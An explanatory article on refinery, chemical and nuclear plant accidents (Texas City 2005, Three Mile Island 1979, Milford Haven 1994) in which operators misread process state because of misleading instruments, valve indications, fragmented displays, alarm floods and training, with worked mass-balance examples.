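# Refinery and chemical plant accidents in which operators misread the state of the process

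## How control room operators know what a plant is doing

Oil refineries and chemical plants heat, pump and react large quantities of flammable or toxic material inside closed steel equipment. Operators work mostly in a control room some distance away and follow the process on screens. At 1:04 p.m. on 23 March 2005, a screen at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, showed about 8 feet of liquid in a distillation tower (a tall column that separates liquids by their boiling points) when the tower actually held 158 feet. Sixteen minutes later, vapour from the overflowing liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

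All the screens in the control room were working that day, but none of the operators who were starting up the tower knew that it was overfilling. In similar accidents at other plants, trained people acted for hours on a mistaken understanding of the process. Knowing how operators get information about a plant helps explain how this can happen.

### From the vessel to the screen

The plant state is the set of actual levels, flows, pressures, temperatures and valve positions in the plant, whether or not anyone can see them. Information about it reaches operators in stages. A sensor responds physically to one property at one place, for example when a float rises or a strip of metal bends. A transmitter converts that response into a standard signal. A level transmitter's signal gives the level as a percentage of the vertical range that the instrument covers, with 0% at the bottom of the range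 and 100% at the top.

The signal then goes to the distributed control system (DCS), the networked computers that read a plant's instruments, move its valves, and show values and alarms to operators. The 2023 guide to industrial control system security from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a DCS as having local controllers, which each control one part of the process, and a supervisory level, which sends them targets and collects data. This division limits how far a single fault can spread.

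A board operator runs a process unit from the control room screens. Outside operators work at the equipment, where they can turn hand valves, listen to a pump, or read a sight glass, a window on the side of a vessel where the liquid is visible. They keep in touch with the board operator by radio and telephone.

At Texas City, for example, one board operator watched three process units from a control room about 500 feet from the unit with the tower. The control board had eight monitors, four of which could be split into quarters, for 20 windows in all, and another four monitors for critical alarms. Three of the 20 windows held running lists of alarms. The operator chose what the others showed from a set of diagrams that each covered part of a unit, so what the operator knew about the plant depended partly on which diagrams were open.

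### A control loop

Operators adjust some valves themselves, but control loops make most of the adjustments. A control loop links a measurement, a target value and a valve so that the valve moves to bring the measurement to the target.

Take a vessel with liquid flowing in at the top, one level transmitter on its side, and one valve on its outlet pipe. The operator enters a target of 50 per cent, which engineers call the set point. The controller compares the measured level with the target and computes how far open the valve should be. A very simple rule would be:

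valve opening = 40 + 2 × (measured level − 50)

with everything in per cent. At the target the valve stands 40 per cent open, and in this example that lets out exactly as much as comes in. Now the inflow increases and the level climbs to 55. The rule gives 50 per cent, the valve opens further, more liquid leaves, and the rise slows and stops. Real controllers usually add terms for how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing. They repeat the calculation continuously, with cycle times that, by NIST's account, run from milliseconds to minutes.

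An operator can also switch the loop from automatic to manual. The valve then stays where the operator sets it, and nothing corrects the level until the operator does. Starting up a unit requires far more manual control than running it steadily.

The loop can mislead an operator in two ways. First, it regulates the measured level, which may differ from the true level. If the true level is 70 per cent and the transmitter reads 45, the rule gives a valve opening of 30 per cent. The controller partly closes the outlet, the vessel fills faster, and on the screen the loop appears to be correcting a low level. Second, a well-tuned loop can hide a real change. If the inflow rises slowly, the level hardly moves, because the valve keeps opening to compensate. An operator who watches only the level will not notice the change until the valve is fully open and the outflow can no longer keep up.

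### Where the screen and the plant part company

A valve's position on the screen may differ from its actual position. The DCS sends the valve a command, such as to open to 30 per cent or to close, but the valve may stick or lose the compressed air that drives it. Unless the valve has a separate position sensor, the screen can show only the command. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve opened and then failed to close. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the control room light for this valve showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. At the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. Britain's Health and Safety Executive lists this among the failings in the refinery's 1994 accident, in its summary of *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery,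 Milford Haven*.

The simplest way to catch a discrepancy between the screen and the equipment is to send someone to look. In the weeks before the Texas City accident, operators at the control board twice tried to open and close a pressure control valve, while outside operators standing next to it saw that it did not move, which the screen alone would not have shown.

Level transmitters have a different weakness. Many cover only the part of a vessel where the liquid normally stands. The one at Texas City covered 5 feet, within the bottom 9 feet of a 170-foot tower. The heights and percentages in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report fit a simple conversion:

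height in feet = 4 + 0.05 × reading in per cent

A reading of 78 per cent corresponded to a level of 7.9 feet. A reading of 100 per cent corresponded to 9 feet or any height above it, and the remaining 161 feet of the tower had no level measurement.

A displacer level transmitter, the type used at Texas City, can read below 100 per cent even when the vessel is overfilled. The displacer is a weighted body that hangs in the liquid. The more of it the liquid covers, the harder the liquid pushes it upwards, and the transmitter converts that push into a level. The push also depends on the liquid's density, so technicians have to calibrate the transmitter for the actual liquid at its working temperature. Suppose they set it for a density of 700 kilograms per cubic metre and the real density is 560. When the liquid completely covers the displacer, the push is only 560/700 of the full-scale value,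 so the transmitter reads 80 per cent. At that density, the reading stays at 80 per cent however far the liquid rises above the displacer. Most liquids become less dense as they warm, so heating the vessel then lowers the reading even while the level rises. Investigators traced the false reading at Texas City to a calibration that did not match the liquid's density, probably because the instrument's data sheet was out of date.

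Even when every number is correct, a display can spread related numbers across different pages. The Texas City operator could see how much liquid was entering the unit on one page and how much was leaving on another. There was an "Overall" page, but it had less detail than the others. The Health and Safety Executive similarly criticized the control panel graphics at Milford Haven for giving no adequate overview of the process. With such a display, the operator has to think of comparing two figures, then remember one while switching to the page that shows the other.

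### Checking the screen with a mass balance

The comparison is worth making because matter does not vanish. A mass balance is a check that what enters a vessel, less what leaves it, equals what has accumulated inside:

accumulation = inflow − outflow

Imagine a tank 10 metres tall with a floor area of 20 square metres and 3 metres of liquid in it:

If liquid flows into a vessel at 100 m³ per hour and out at 60 m³ per hour, it accumulates at 40 m³ per hour. After 3 hours, the vessel holds 120 m³ more liquid. If the vessel has a cross-section of 20 m², the level has risen by 6 metres, from 3 metres to 9 metres.

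If the level transmitter has read a steady 3 metres throughout, something is wrong with it or with one of the flow meters, or liquid is escaping by a route that has no meter. The balance doesn't show which of these is happening, but it does show, without extra instruments, that the overall picture on the screen is wrong.

Small meter errors add up in a material balance. A meter that reads 5 cubic metres an hour too high adds 120 cubic metres of nonexistent liquid over a day. Inflow minus outflow always equals the change in a vessel's contents by mass, but this holds for volume only while the density stays constant, and heating a vessel can raise its level with no net inflow. A balance is therefore a good way to find a large surplus that has lasted for hours, but a poor way to find a slow leak. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says operators use this method when flows may be out of balance or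 a level is in doubt, and lists start-up among the times to use it. Someone still has to do the calculation unless engineers have programmed the DCS to do it and display the result.

### Alarms and trips

Nobody can watch several hundred values at once, so the control system also checks them against limits. An alarm signals to the operator that something has gone outside its limits and needs a response. The international standard for alarm systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), gives their primary function as notifying operators of abnormal conditions or equipment malfunctions and supporting the response. Alarms appear on a screen or on an annunciator, a panel of labelled windows that light up.

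Alarm priority is the rank that engineers give each alarm in advance so that operators know which to deal with first when several arrive together. Engineers usually base it on how bad the consequences would be and how little time there is to prevent them. At Texas City the ranks were low, high, and emergency or critical. A critical alarm changed colour and blinked on a separate monitor.

If the DCS computes a high-level alarm from the same transmitter that supplies the level on the screen, one fault in that transmitter can falsify both. For this reason, some vessels have a second alarm with a separate sensor. The Texas City tower had one alarm from the level transmitter, set at 72 per cent, and another from a separate switch that was meant to act at a height of about 78 per cent. But when a second alarm is silent, operators cannot tell from the silence alone whether the level is safe or the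 switch is broken.

A trip shuts down equipment without waiting for an operator to decide. The furnace that heated the Texas City tower had a trip that closed the fuel gas valve if too little liquid flowed through the furnace tubes. In the invented tank, engineers might set an alarm at 8 metres and a trip that closes the inlet at 9.5 metres. If the level is rising 2 metres an hour, the operator has 45 minutes after the alarm to find the cause and act before the trip closes the inlet.

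That holds only if the trip does not depend on whatever has already failed. Independent protection is a safety device with its own sensor, logic and actuator, separate from the control system. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept such systems physically apart from the rest of the controls and unconnected to them, and that some modern designs now let the two communicate. Separation matters in the tank because a trip that takes its level from the transmitter stuck at 3 metres will never act.

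### What the operator believes

A mental model is an operator's picture of the plant's state and of how the plant will respond to an action. Operators need one to connect the separate numbers on the screen, estimate what no instrument measures, and predict what should happen next. The model also affects which readings they doubt. The Texas City board operator saw the level reading fall for three hours and believed it, because in his experience the level did drop as the tower heated up.

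Situation awareness theory distinguishes three kinds of error. In the first, the operator does not see a value at all, for example because a tank's outflow is on a page that nobody has opened or its alarm has scrolled off the list.

An operator can also see a value and misunderstand it. If a failed transmitter shows a steady level of 3 metres, the operator may conclude that inflow and outflow match. The reasoning can be sound and the conclusion still false, because the reading is wrong. It would be odd to call this carelessness, although a mass balance would have revealed the error.

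The remaining error is misjudging what the plant will do next. An operator may know that the tank's level is 8 metres and rising, and open the outlet wide to lower it. The outlet feeds a drum with a quarter of the tank's floor area, so each metre drained from the tank raises the drum's level by up to four metres, and the drum overflows. A better display of the tank or a second level transmitter on it would not have helped, because the operator did not know how the plant would respond.

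Evidence on how operators come to misread the state of a plant comes from official investigations of eight accidents, and from alarm logs, surveys, psychological theory and simulator experiments with operators. In the plants where the accidents happened, engineers had written the control rules, so any lessons for plants run by controllers fitted to data are inferences.

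## Three Mile Island, 1979: what the investigations found

Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a nuclear power station, but its 1979 accident is the best-documented case of operators misreading an automated process. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), whose twelve members were led by the mathematician John Kemeny, took more than 150 formal depositions in six months and collected enough documents to fill about 300 feet of shelving. Many of the plant's readings survived because the reactor's supplier had fitted a data recorder for start-up and never removed it.

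The equipment that misled the operators was similar to a refinery's, with a closed loop of hot liquid, a vessel with a level transmitter, a relief valve and a large panel of alarms. Chemical engineers have studied the accident for that reason. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023), an entry in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' database of lessons from accidents, lists the lack of a position indicator on the relief valve and the excess of poorly prioritised alarms among the root causes. Unlike a refinery furnace, which stops producing heat when its fuel is cut off, a reactor core goes on producing some heat after shutdown, so a loss of coolant stays dangerous for hours.

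### The cooling system

In the plant's Unit 2, four pumps circulated water through a closed loop called the reactor coolant system. The water picked up heat in the reactor core, then flowed through tubes in two steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water, the feedwater, that surrounded the tubes. The feedwater boiled, and the steam drove the turbine. The plant kept the coolant at 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), almost 150 times atmospheric pressure, to prevent it from boiling.

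A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the loop, set that pressure. It usually held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. Heating the water raised the steam pressure, and cooling the water lowered it. The steam also acted as a cushion, because steam compresses easily and water hardly at all.

The pilot-operated relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer. When the pressure rose too high, it opened and let steam out through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building, the concrete structure around the reactor. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could close a second valve in the same line, the block valve. If the loop lost coolant, emergency pumps could inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute at high pressure.

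### From the first pump failure to the closed block valve

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 per cent power, the feedwater pumps began to stop. The probable cause was water leaking into the compressed-air system that controlled the valves of a feedwater purifier, which had happened at least twice before. Within two seconds the turbine tripped. The coolant was no longer losing enough heat, so it warmed and expanded, compressing the steam in the pressurizer until the relief valve opened at 2,255 psi. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and halted the nuclear reaction. Up to this point the plant had responded as designed.

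The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open. The pressure kept falling, while the water level in the pressurizer rose from the 48th second. After two minutes the pressure dropped sharply and the emergency injection pumps started automatically. The level kept rising. Within about three minutes Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators then began to drain coolant through another outlet, the let-down line.

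In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through the relief valve and the let-down line, more than a third of the coolant system's capacity. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, a third of what the injection pumps could have supplied at full flow.

Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the four coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and piping, so they stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core. By about 6:00, radiation alarms in the containment building gave the first evidence that fuel rods had burst.

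At 6:22, after the relief valve had been open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, the operators closed the block valve. The Commission could not establish whose idea it was. The supplier's representative at the plant recalled asking about the block valve during a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

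This stopped the leak, but operators did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and then only for 18 minutes. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water. Operators resumed a high rate of injection at 8:26, but the water probably did not cover the core again until about 10:30. The Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the investigators expected a negligible effect on people's physical health.

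### Why the level rose while the plant was losing coolant

In normal operation the pressurizer is the only part of the coolant system that isn't full of water, so any surplus or shortage of water changes its level. No instrument measured how much water stood over the core, so the operators judged it from the pressurizer level.

That works only while the rest of the loop contains no steam. The boiling point of water depends on pressure: about 650°F at the plant's normal pressure, but only about 545°F at 1,000 psi. As the pressure fell, the boiling point came down to the temperature of the coolant, and between five and six minutes into the accident steam bubbles began to form in the loop. They took up space and pushed liquid into the pressurizer. In terms of volume:

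water in the pressurizer = water in the whole system − volume of the loop + steam in the loop

Suppose the pressurizer starts with its usual 800 cubic feet of water. The system then loses 500 cubic feet through the open valve, and 900 cubic feet of steam forms in the loop. The pressurizer now holds 800 − 500 + 900 = 1,200 cubic feet. Its level has risen by half, although there is less water in the system than before. (The two changes are invented for the example.)

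The level had already risen before boiling began, for less misleading reasons. The operators had started a pump to make up for the coolant shrinking as it cooled, and for a short time more water was entering than leaving. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the coolant warmed and expanded again. By the time steam was driving the level up, the operators had watched it rise for several minutes and had cut the injection.

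The water level in the pressurizer at Three Mile Island really was high, but the operators wrongly concluded from it that the whole system had plenty of water. This differs from Texas City, where the level transmitter gave a false reading.

The operators' training encouraged this conclusion. They had learned to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, a condition they called "going solid". Without the cushion of steam, pressure is hard to control and can damage the system. Frederick told the Commission that the rapid rise "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive", and that he expected the system to go solid soon. Devanney writes in *A Little Background*, an essay that draws on the official reports, that the training simulator always showed pressure and pressurizer level moving in the same direction, and that it stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill. Trainees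 would therefore not have seen the level rise as the pressure fell.

### The light, the tag and the alarms

The relief valve had stuck open about a year before the accident, and the plant responded by putting an indicator light for it in the control room. But the light showed only the command signal to the valve. When the electric power that held the valve open went off, the light showed this, and the operators wrongly assumed that the valve had shut.

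The operators made a similar mistake with the emergency feedwater. Three backup pumps started automatically when the main ones stopped, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But no water was reaching the steam generators, because a valve on each of the two supply lines was closed. Two lights on the panel showed this, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and no one knows why the operator missed the other. The second control room operator, Craig Faust, found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion as the operators looked for their main problem.

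More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. This was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The Commission found that the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point, so some of the information was lost. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and several instruments went off their scales.

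Even on ordinary days, trouble was hard to spot on the panel. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. The plant's engineering firm had recognized the danger of too many alarms during design but had not resolved it. An operator had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, also without result.

### Signs of the leak

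The operators also had good evidence that the valve was open, because the drain pipe below it was hot. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But a slight leak from the relief valve or another valve had kept the pipe well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident, but the recorded temperatures reached 285°F.

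Zewe told the Commission that he attributed the high temperature reading to leftover heat. The relief valve had opened at the start, as it should, and he expected the pipe to take some time to cool. This explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. The crew already had two harmless explanations for a high reading, however, and did not reconsider the cause.

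At 4:11 an alarm also signalled a high water level in the sump, the pit in the containment building that collects leaked water. Four minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst and released more water. A colleague in a neighbouring building then telephoned Frederick to say that the sump held more than 6 feet of water, and the control room computer showed the same figure. Frederick recommended shutting off the sump pumps because he still did not know where the water came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building.

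The temperature and pressure in the containment building were climbing too, and the operators turned on fans and cooling equipment. A neutron detector read unusually high because steam was displacing water in the core, but no one recognized what the reading meant. When the coolant pumps shook, the operators stopped them. They dealt competently with several of these symptoms but did not ask what single fault could produce all of them.

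Falling pressure was perhaps the plainest sign that the system was losing coolant. The Commission thought the operators should have recognized the loss when pressure fell and coolant temperature stayed constant after injection had begun. Both values were displayed, but nothing on the panel combined them to show that the water was at its boiling point. Someone had to compare them, much as someone at Texas City would have had to compare flows on two separate pages.

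George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and noticed that the pressurizer level was high although the pressure was low. He had never seen that combination before and could not explain it. "I felt we were experiencing a very unusual situation," he testified. The relief valve stayed open for another hour and a half.

More senior people made similar mistakes later in the day. The overheated fuel casings had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded inside the containment building at 1:50 p.m. People in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a pressure rise of 28 psi. Michael Ross, a supervisor from the station's other reactor, looked at the chart within a minute or two and thought an instrument might have malfunctioned. Others thought a ventilation damper had slammed. Nobody realized there had been an explosion until late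 the next day.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Something very similar had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened and failed to close. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) study of accident precursors attributed the failure to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. According to another NRC account, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes.

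Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, recounts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also saw the pressurizer level rise and turned off the injection. Five licensed operators took part in the decision or accepted it without objecting. After about 20 minutes they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. Although they now understood why the level was high, they were still reluctant to restart the injection because of the level reading and what they had been taught about it.

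The Davis-Besse crew found the fault about two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island. Their reactor was also easier to deal with. It had been running at only 9 per cent power, so the core had much less leftover heat, and 20 minutes without proper injection did no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox later wrote in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

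Several people saw the danger and put it in writing:

- On 1 November 1977 a Babcock & Wilcox engineer named Kelly pointed out that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection without regard to pressure. He suggested guidelines for operators and asked colleagues for their thoughts.
- In January 1978 an NRC official noted that operators were likely to make errors in such an event.
- In February 1978, 13 months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company in strong terms to send clear instructions to operators.
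- In April 1978 the company received an analysis of rising level and falling pressure from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. It took nine months to reply.

The plants received no new instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

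Kelly's colleague Walters replied to his memo on 10 November 1977, after consulting the training department, and the reply helps explain why the company did not act. As Derivan reads it, Walters believed that the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly given their training, and he assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction when a reactor lost coolant. The training department made the same assumption, although events at Davis-Besse had already contradicted it. Derivan thought Kelly's memo did not help because it never mentioned that boiling in the loop had driven the level up.

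### Was it operator error?

Other investigations had named "operator error" as the fundamental cause because the accident would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The Commission agreed that this was true but did not think it explained the fundamental causes. It found that training had left even senior operators unprepared for such a confusing accident. It also found that the emergency procedures could be read as calling for the actions that did the harm, that the lessons of earlier incidents had not reached the control room, and that the room was badly designed for an emergency. Given these deficiencies, the Commission was convinced that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The sociologist Charles Perrow later extended this conclusion to other complex plants.

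It did not clear the operators, however. It still called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident.

A second official inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, had also examined the operators' training on the simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, the plant's supplier. Derivan argues that both inquiries avoided the root cause. The company taught a rule about injection, and its examiners failed candidates who broke it. The rule was correct for leaks from the water-filled parts of the system, where level and pressure fall together, but the company did not understand how the plant would respond to a leak from the steam space at the top of the pressurizer. Derivan suspects that the investigators left this out partly because a lawsuit between the plant's owner and the supplier was coming.

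Derivan offers no document to support that suspicion, and the Commission omitted less than he suggests. It stated that the lack of understanding behind the operators' actions also existed at the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. Derivan also has a personal stake in the question, since he made the same decision.

His best argument is that about a dozen operators at two plants, 18 months apart, responded to the same readings in the same way, and all believed they were right. Shared training explains this agreement much better than carelessness, since at least some careless operators would probably have acted differently or objected.

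Some of what went wrong had more to do with how the plant was run than with the operators' training or what they believed on the morning of the accident. The plant had a written rule to close the block valve when the drain pipe passed 130°F, but operators and managers had ignored it for weeks. Following it would have closed off the line before the relief valve stuck.

### What the automatic systems did

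The automatic injection started correctly as the pressure dropped and supplied more than enough water to make up for the leak. The operators then overrode it because of the level in the pressurizer. The Commission found that if they had left the pumps running, the core would not have been damaged, even with the relief valve stuck open.

Other automatic equipment performed less well. The relief valve failed, and no automatic system closed the block valve behind it, so the leak continued until someone closed that valve. The containment building was designed to seal automatically only when the pressure inside reached about 4 psi, not in response to radiation or the start of emergency injection. The operators had kept the pressure below that limit by running the fans and cooling equipment, so the building did not seal until nearly four hours into the accident. Newer NRC criteria required a building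 to seal on any two of three signs: rising pressure, rising radiation or the start of emergency cooling. Three Mile Island was exempt because it already had its construction permit. According to the Commission, the late sealing made little difference, because some of the radioactive material escaped afterwards through leaks in the let-down system, which continued to carry contaminated water out of the building.

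## Milford Haven, 1994: what the investigation found

At 1:23 p.m. on Sunday 24 July 1994, a cloud of hydrocarbon vapour exploded at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A control valve had been stuck shut since about 8:50 that morning, although the control system indicated that it was open. As at Three Mile Island, the operators could see the command sent to a valve but not the valve's actual position.

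The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously. Nobody died, partly because it was a Sunday and few people were at work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which keeps a database of industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards, puts the property damage and clean-up at $77.5 million and the lost business at $70.5 million. About a tenth of Britain's refining capacity was out of use for four and a half months. Texaco and Gulf Oil, the plant's joint owners, pleaded guilty to four charges and paid fines of £100,000 each, according to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000).

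The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its full investigation report in 1997. It found that the direct cause of the explosion was a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems. A lightning storm had upset the refinery five hours before the explosion. Early press coverage connected the two, and The Independent placed the first blast in a crude oil unit that lightning had struck earlier in the day, but the HSE found that the explosion happened in another unit.

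### The vessels and the valves between them

The explosion began in the fluidised catalytic cracking unit, which breaks long hydrocarbon molecules into the shorter ones used mainly in fuels. After the reaction, a series of vessels separates the products by boiling point. Five pieces of equipment matter here:

- The deethaniser is a column that boils off ethane and lighter gases. The remaining liquid flows out at the bottom through a control valve, valve A.
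- The debutaniser receives that liquid and boils off butane and similar gases. What remains is naphtha, a liquid much like petrol, which leaves through valve B. This was the valve that stuck, and its tag on the plant was FV-436.
- The naphtha splitter receives the naphtha and divides it into a lighter and a heavier part.
- The wet gas compressor takes gas from earlier in the process and pressurizes it, so that the useful part condenses and can go on to the deethaniser. ("Wet" means that the gas contains hydrocarbons that condense easily.)
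- The flare drum, or knock-out drum, catches liquid from the pipes that lead to the flare, the tall stack where a refinery burns off gas it cannot keep. Only gas should leave the drum for the stack.

Control loops set the outlet valves according to the level in each vessel. *Explosion et incendies*, an analysis by the Belgian government's chemical safety directorate (Direction risques chimiques), identifies the lack of any loop regulating the flow into a vessel as a weakness. A vessel was therefore safe only as long as its maximum outflow exceeded its maximum inflow. With an outlet valve stuck shut, nothing could leave at the bottom, and no loop would reduce the feed.

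### From the storm to the explosion

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 7:20 and 9:00 a.m. According to the Joint Research Centre, lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds and caused further dips. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly, pressure rose in the crude oil column, and its safety valves released vapour that another lightning strike ignited. The operators shut down the crude unit and, during the morning, every other process unit except the cracking unit.

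The cracking unit briefly lost its feed between 7:47 and 8:00. Two more power interruptions followed at 8:27 and 8:29. As the feed fluctuated, the level in the deethaniser fell and valve A closed. That cut off the debutaniser's supply, so its level fell too, and valve B closed. The control loops had worked correctly so far.

When the deethaniser's level recovered, valve A reopened and liquid flowed into the debutaniser again. Valve B should then have opened. The control system signalled it to open, and by 9:40 the signal had reached fully open, but the valve did not move.

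The debutaniser filled with liquid, which could then escape only through the pressure relief valves to the flare drum. For the next few hours the operators tried to bring the unit back to normal, while liquid collected in the drum faster than the pumps removed it. Eventually liquid entered the drum's outlet pipe, which was meant only for gas. The liquid struck an elbow in the pipe and broke it.

About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped in pulses. The cloud drifted through the unit until a heater about 110 metres away ignited it, some 30 seconds after the pipe broke. The explosion disabled the flare system, which left no safe way to dispose of the remaining gas. Firefighters cooled the neighbouring vessels and let the fires burn until Tuesday evening.

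### The readings on either side of valve B

The control system indicated that valve B was open, and a nearby instrument indicated flow, so the operators had two reasons to think that naphtha was flowing through the valve. Checking one against the other would have made an operator more confident.

Other readings suggested the opposite. The naphtha splitter, the next vessel downstream, read empty for about four hours. Upstream, the debutaniser was overfull and its relief valves were lifting. The table compares these signs with what an operator could expect in each case.

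| Sign | If valve B was open | If valve B was stuck shut |
|---|---|---|
| Command signal at fully open | Expected | Equally expected, since the signal does not depend on the valve |
| Nearby instrument indicates flow | Expected | Possible only if the instrument is wrong |
| Debutaniser overfull | Needs another explanation | Expected |
| Naphtha splitter empty for hours | Needs another explanation | Expected |

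The command signal does not show whether the valve is open or closed. The flow reading suggests that it is open, but a single faulty instrument would explain that reading. If the valve were open, the full vessel upstream and the empty vessel downstream would each need a separate explanation.

A rough mass balance gives the same answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the flow instrument read 60 cubic metres an hour and the splitter's level transmitter covered a volume of 20 cubic metres. The splitter's level control would have closed the outlet when the vessel was empty. Even if half the incoming naphtha boiled and left at the top, the other half would have raised the level from 0 to 100 per cent in 40 minutes. The level transmitter could not still read zero after four hours unless it or the flow instrument was wrong, and the overfull debutaniser makes a fault in the flow instrument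 more likely.

This reasoning is quick on paper, where the four signs are listed together, but no display in the control room combined them. An operator had to suspect the valve first, then collect the evidence. For this reason, the HSE later recommended overview displays with mass balance summaries. Direction risques chimiques also criticizes the screens for relying too much on text where colour and brightness would have worked better.

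According to the Joint Research Centre, the operators were also inadequately trained to handle a long upset, and one lesson of the investigation was to teach staff simple volume and mass balance checks. Phil Scott, the HSE's principal investigator for chemical plants in the region, told Process Engineering that in the four hours before the explosion nobody worked out what was causing the problem or how serious it was.

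### Why the operators' remedies filled the flare drum

If the debutaniser's liquid outlet was open, the obvious explanation for high pressure in the vessel was too much gas. The operators vented the debutaniser to the wet gas compressor. This would have lowered the pressure if there had been only gas at the top of the vessel, but the vessel was full, so liquid came over as well and collected in a drum at the compressor. The high level in the drum tripped the compressor, which liquid can wreck.

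The trip protected the compressor as intended, but it made the situation at the flare worse. The cracking unit was still producing gas, and with the compressor stopped, that gas had to go to the flare. A large flow of vapour now passed through a drum that was already collecting liquid.

Before they could restart the compressor, the operators had to remove the liquid from its drum, and they used a steam hose to drain it into the flare system. But the debutaniser could supply more liquid for as long as valve B stayed shut. Draining the drum would have been reasonable if the liquid had been left over from the storm's disturbances, because the amount would then have been fixed. The drained liquid joined the liquid from the relief valves in the flare drum. Using a hose this way is itself a change to the plant, and *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) recommends a formal hazard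 analysis for every modification, including those made in an emergency.

A running compressor would take back the gas going to the flare, so restarting it seemed to be the way to relieve the flare. But it would also send condensed liquid to the deethaniser, and from there to the debutaniser. With valve B shut, additional feed could leave only through the relief valves. According to Marsh, attempts to restart the compressor were still going on when the pipe broke.

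Each of these steps addressed a real problem and was sensible given how the operators understood the plant. Stopping the feed to the debutaniser would have kept its level from rising further, whether or not they knew what was wrong with its outlet. But it would also have meant shutting down much of the cracking unit, which they were trying to keep running.

### The alarm record

The cracking unit had about 2,040 configured alarms. The control system, a Honeywell TDC 3000, could rank an alarm as emergency, high or low, or record the event without displaying it. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) calls the system state of the art for its time. But engineers had ranked 87 per cent of the alarms in the control system as high, and Direction risques chimiques found that they had no rule for choosing ranks.

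Alarms had also become very easy to add. In Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* (2024), Trish Kerin, director of the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, said that such control systems were still fairly new in 1994 and that companies had put alarms on almost everything because they could.

During the upset an alarm went off every two to three seconds. In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the record contains 275 alarms:

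10.7 × 60 ÷ 275 = 2.3 seconds per alarm

Two operators were dealing with the 275 alarms. If they had shared them equally, each would have had under five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act on it. Looking only at the high-priority alarms would hardly have shortened the list. If the alarms that went off had the same mix of priorities as the alarms in the system, 239 of the 275 were high priority.

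The figure of 275 comes from the only alarm journal that survived. The control system kept several, but new entries had overwritten the others before anyone could save them, so the true number of alarms in those minutes is unknown and may have been considerably higher. The evidence for the rest of the morning is weaker still. If alarms sounded every two to three seconds from 8:50 a.m. until the explosion, there would have been roughly 5,500 to 8,200, but no surviving record shows whether the rate stayed constant.

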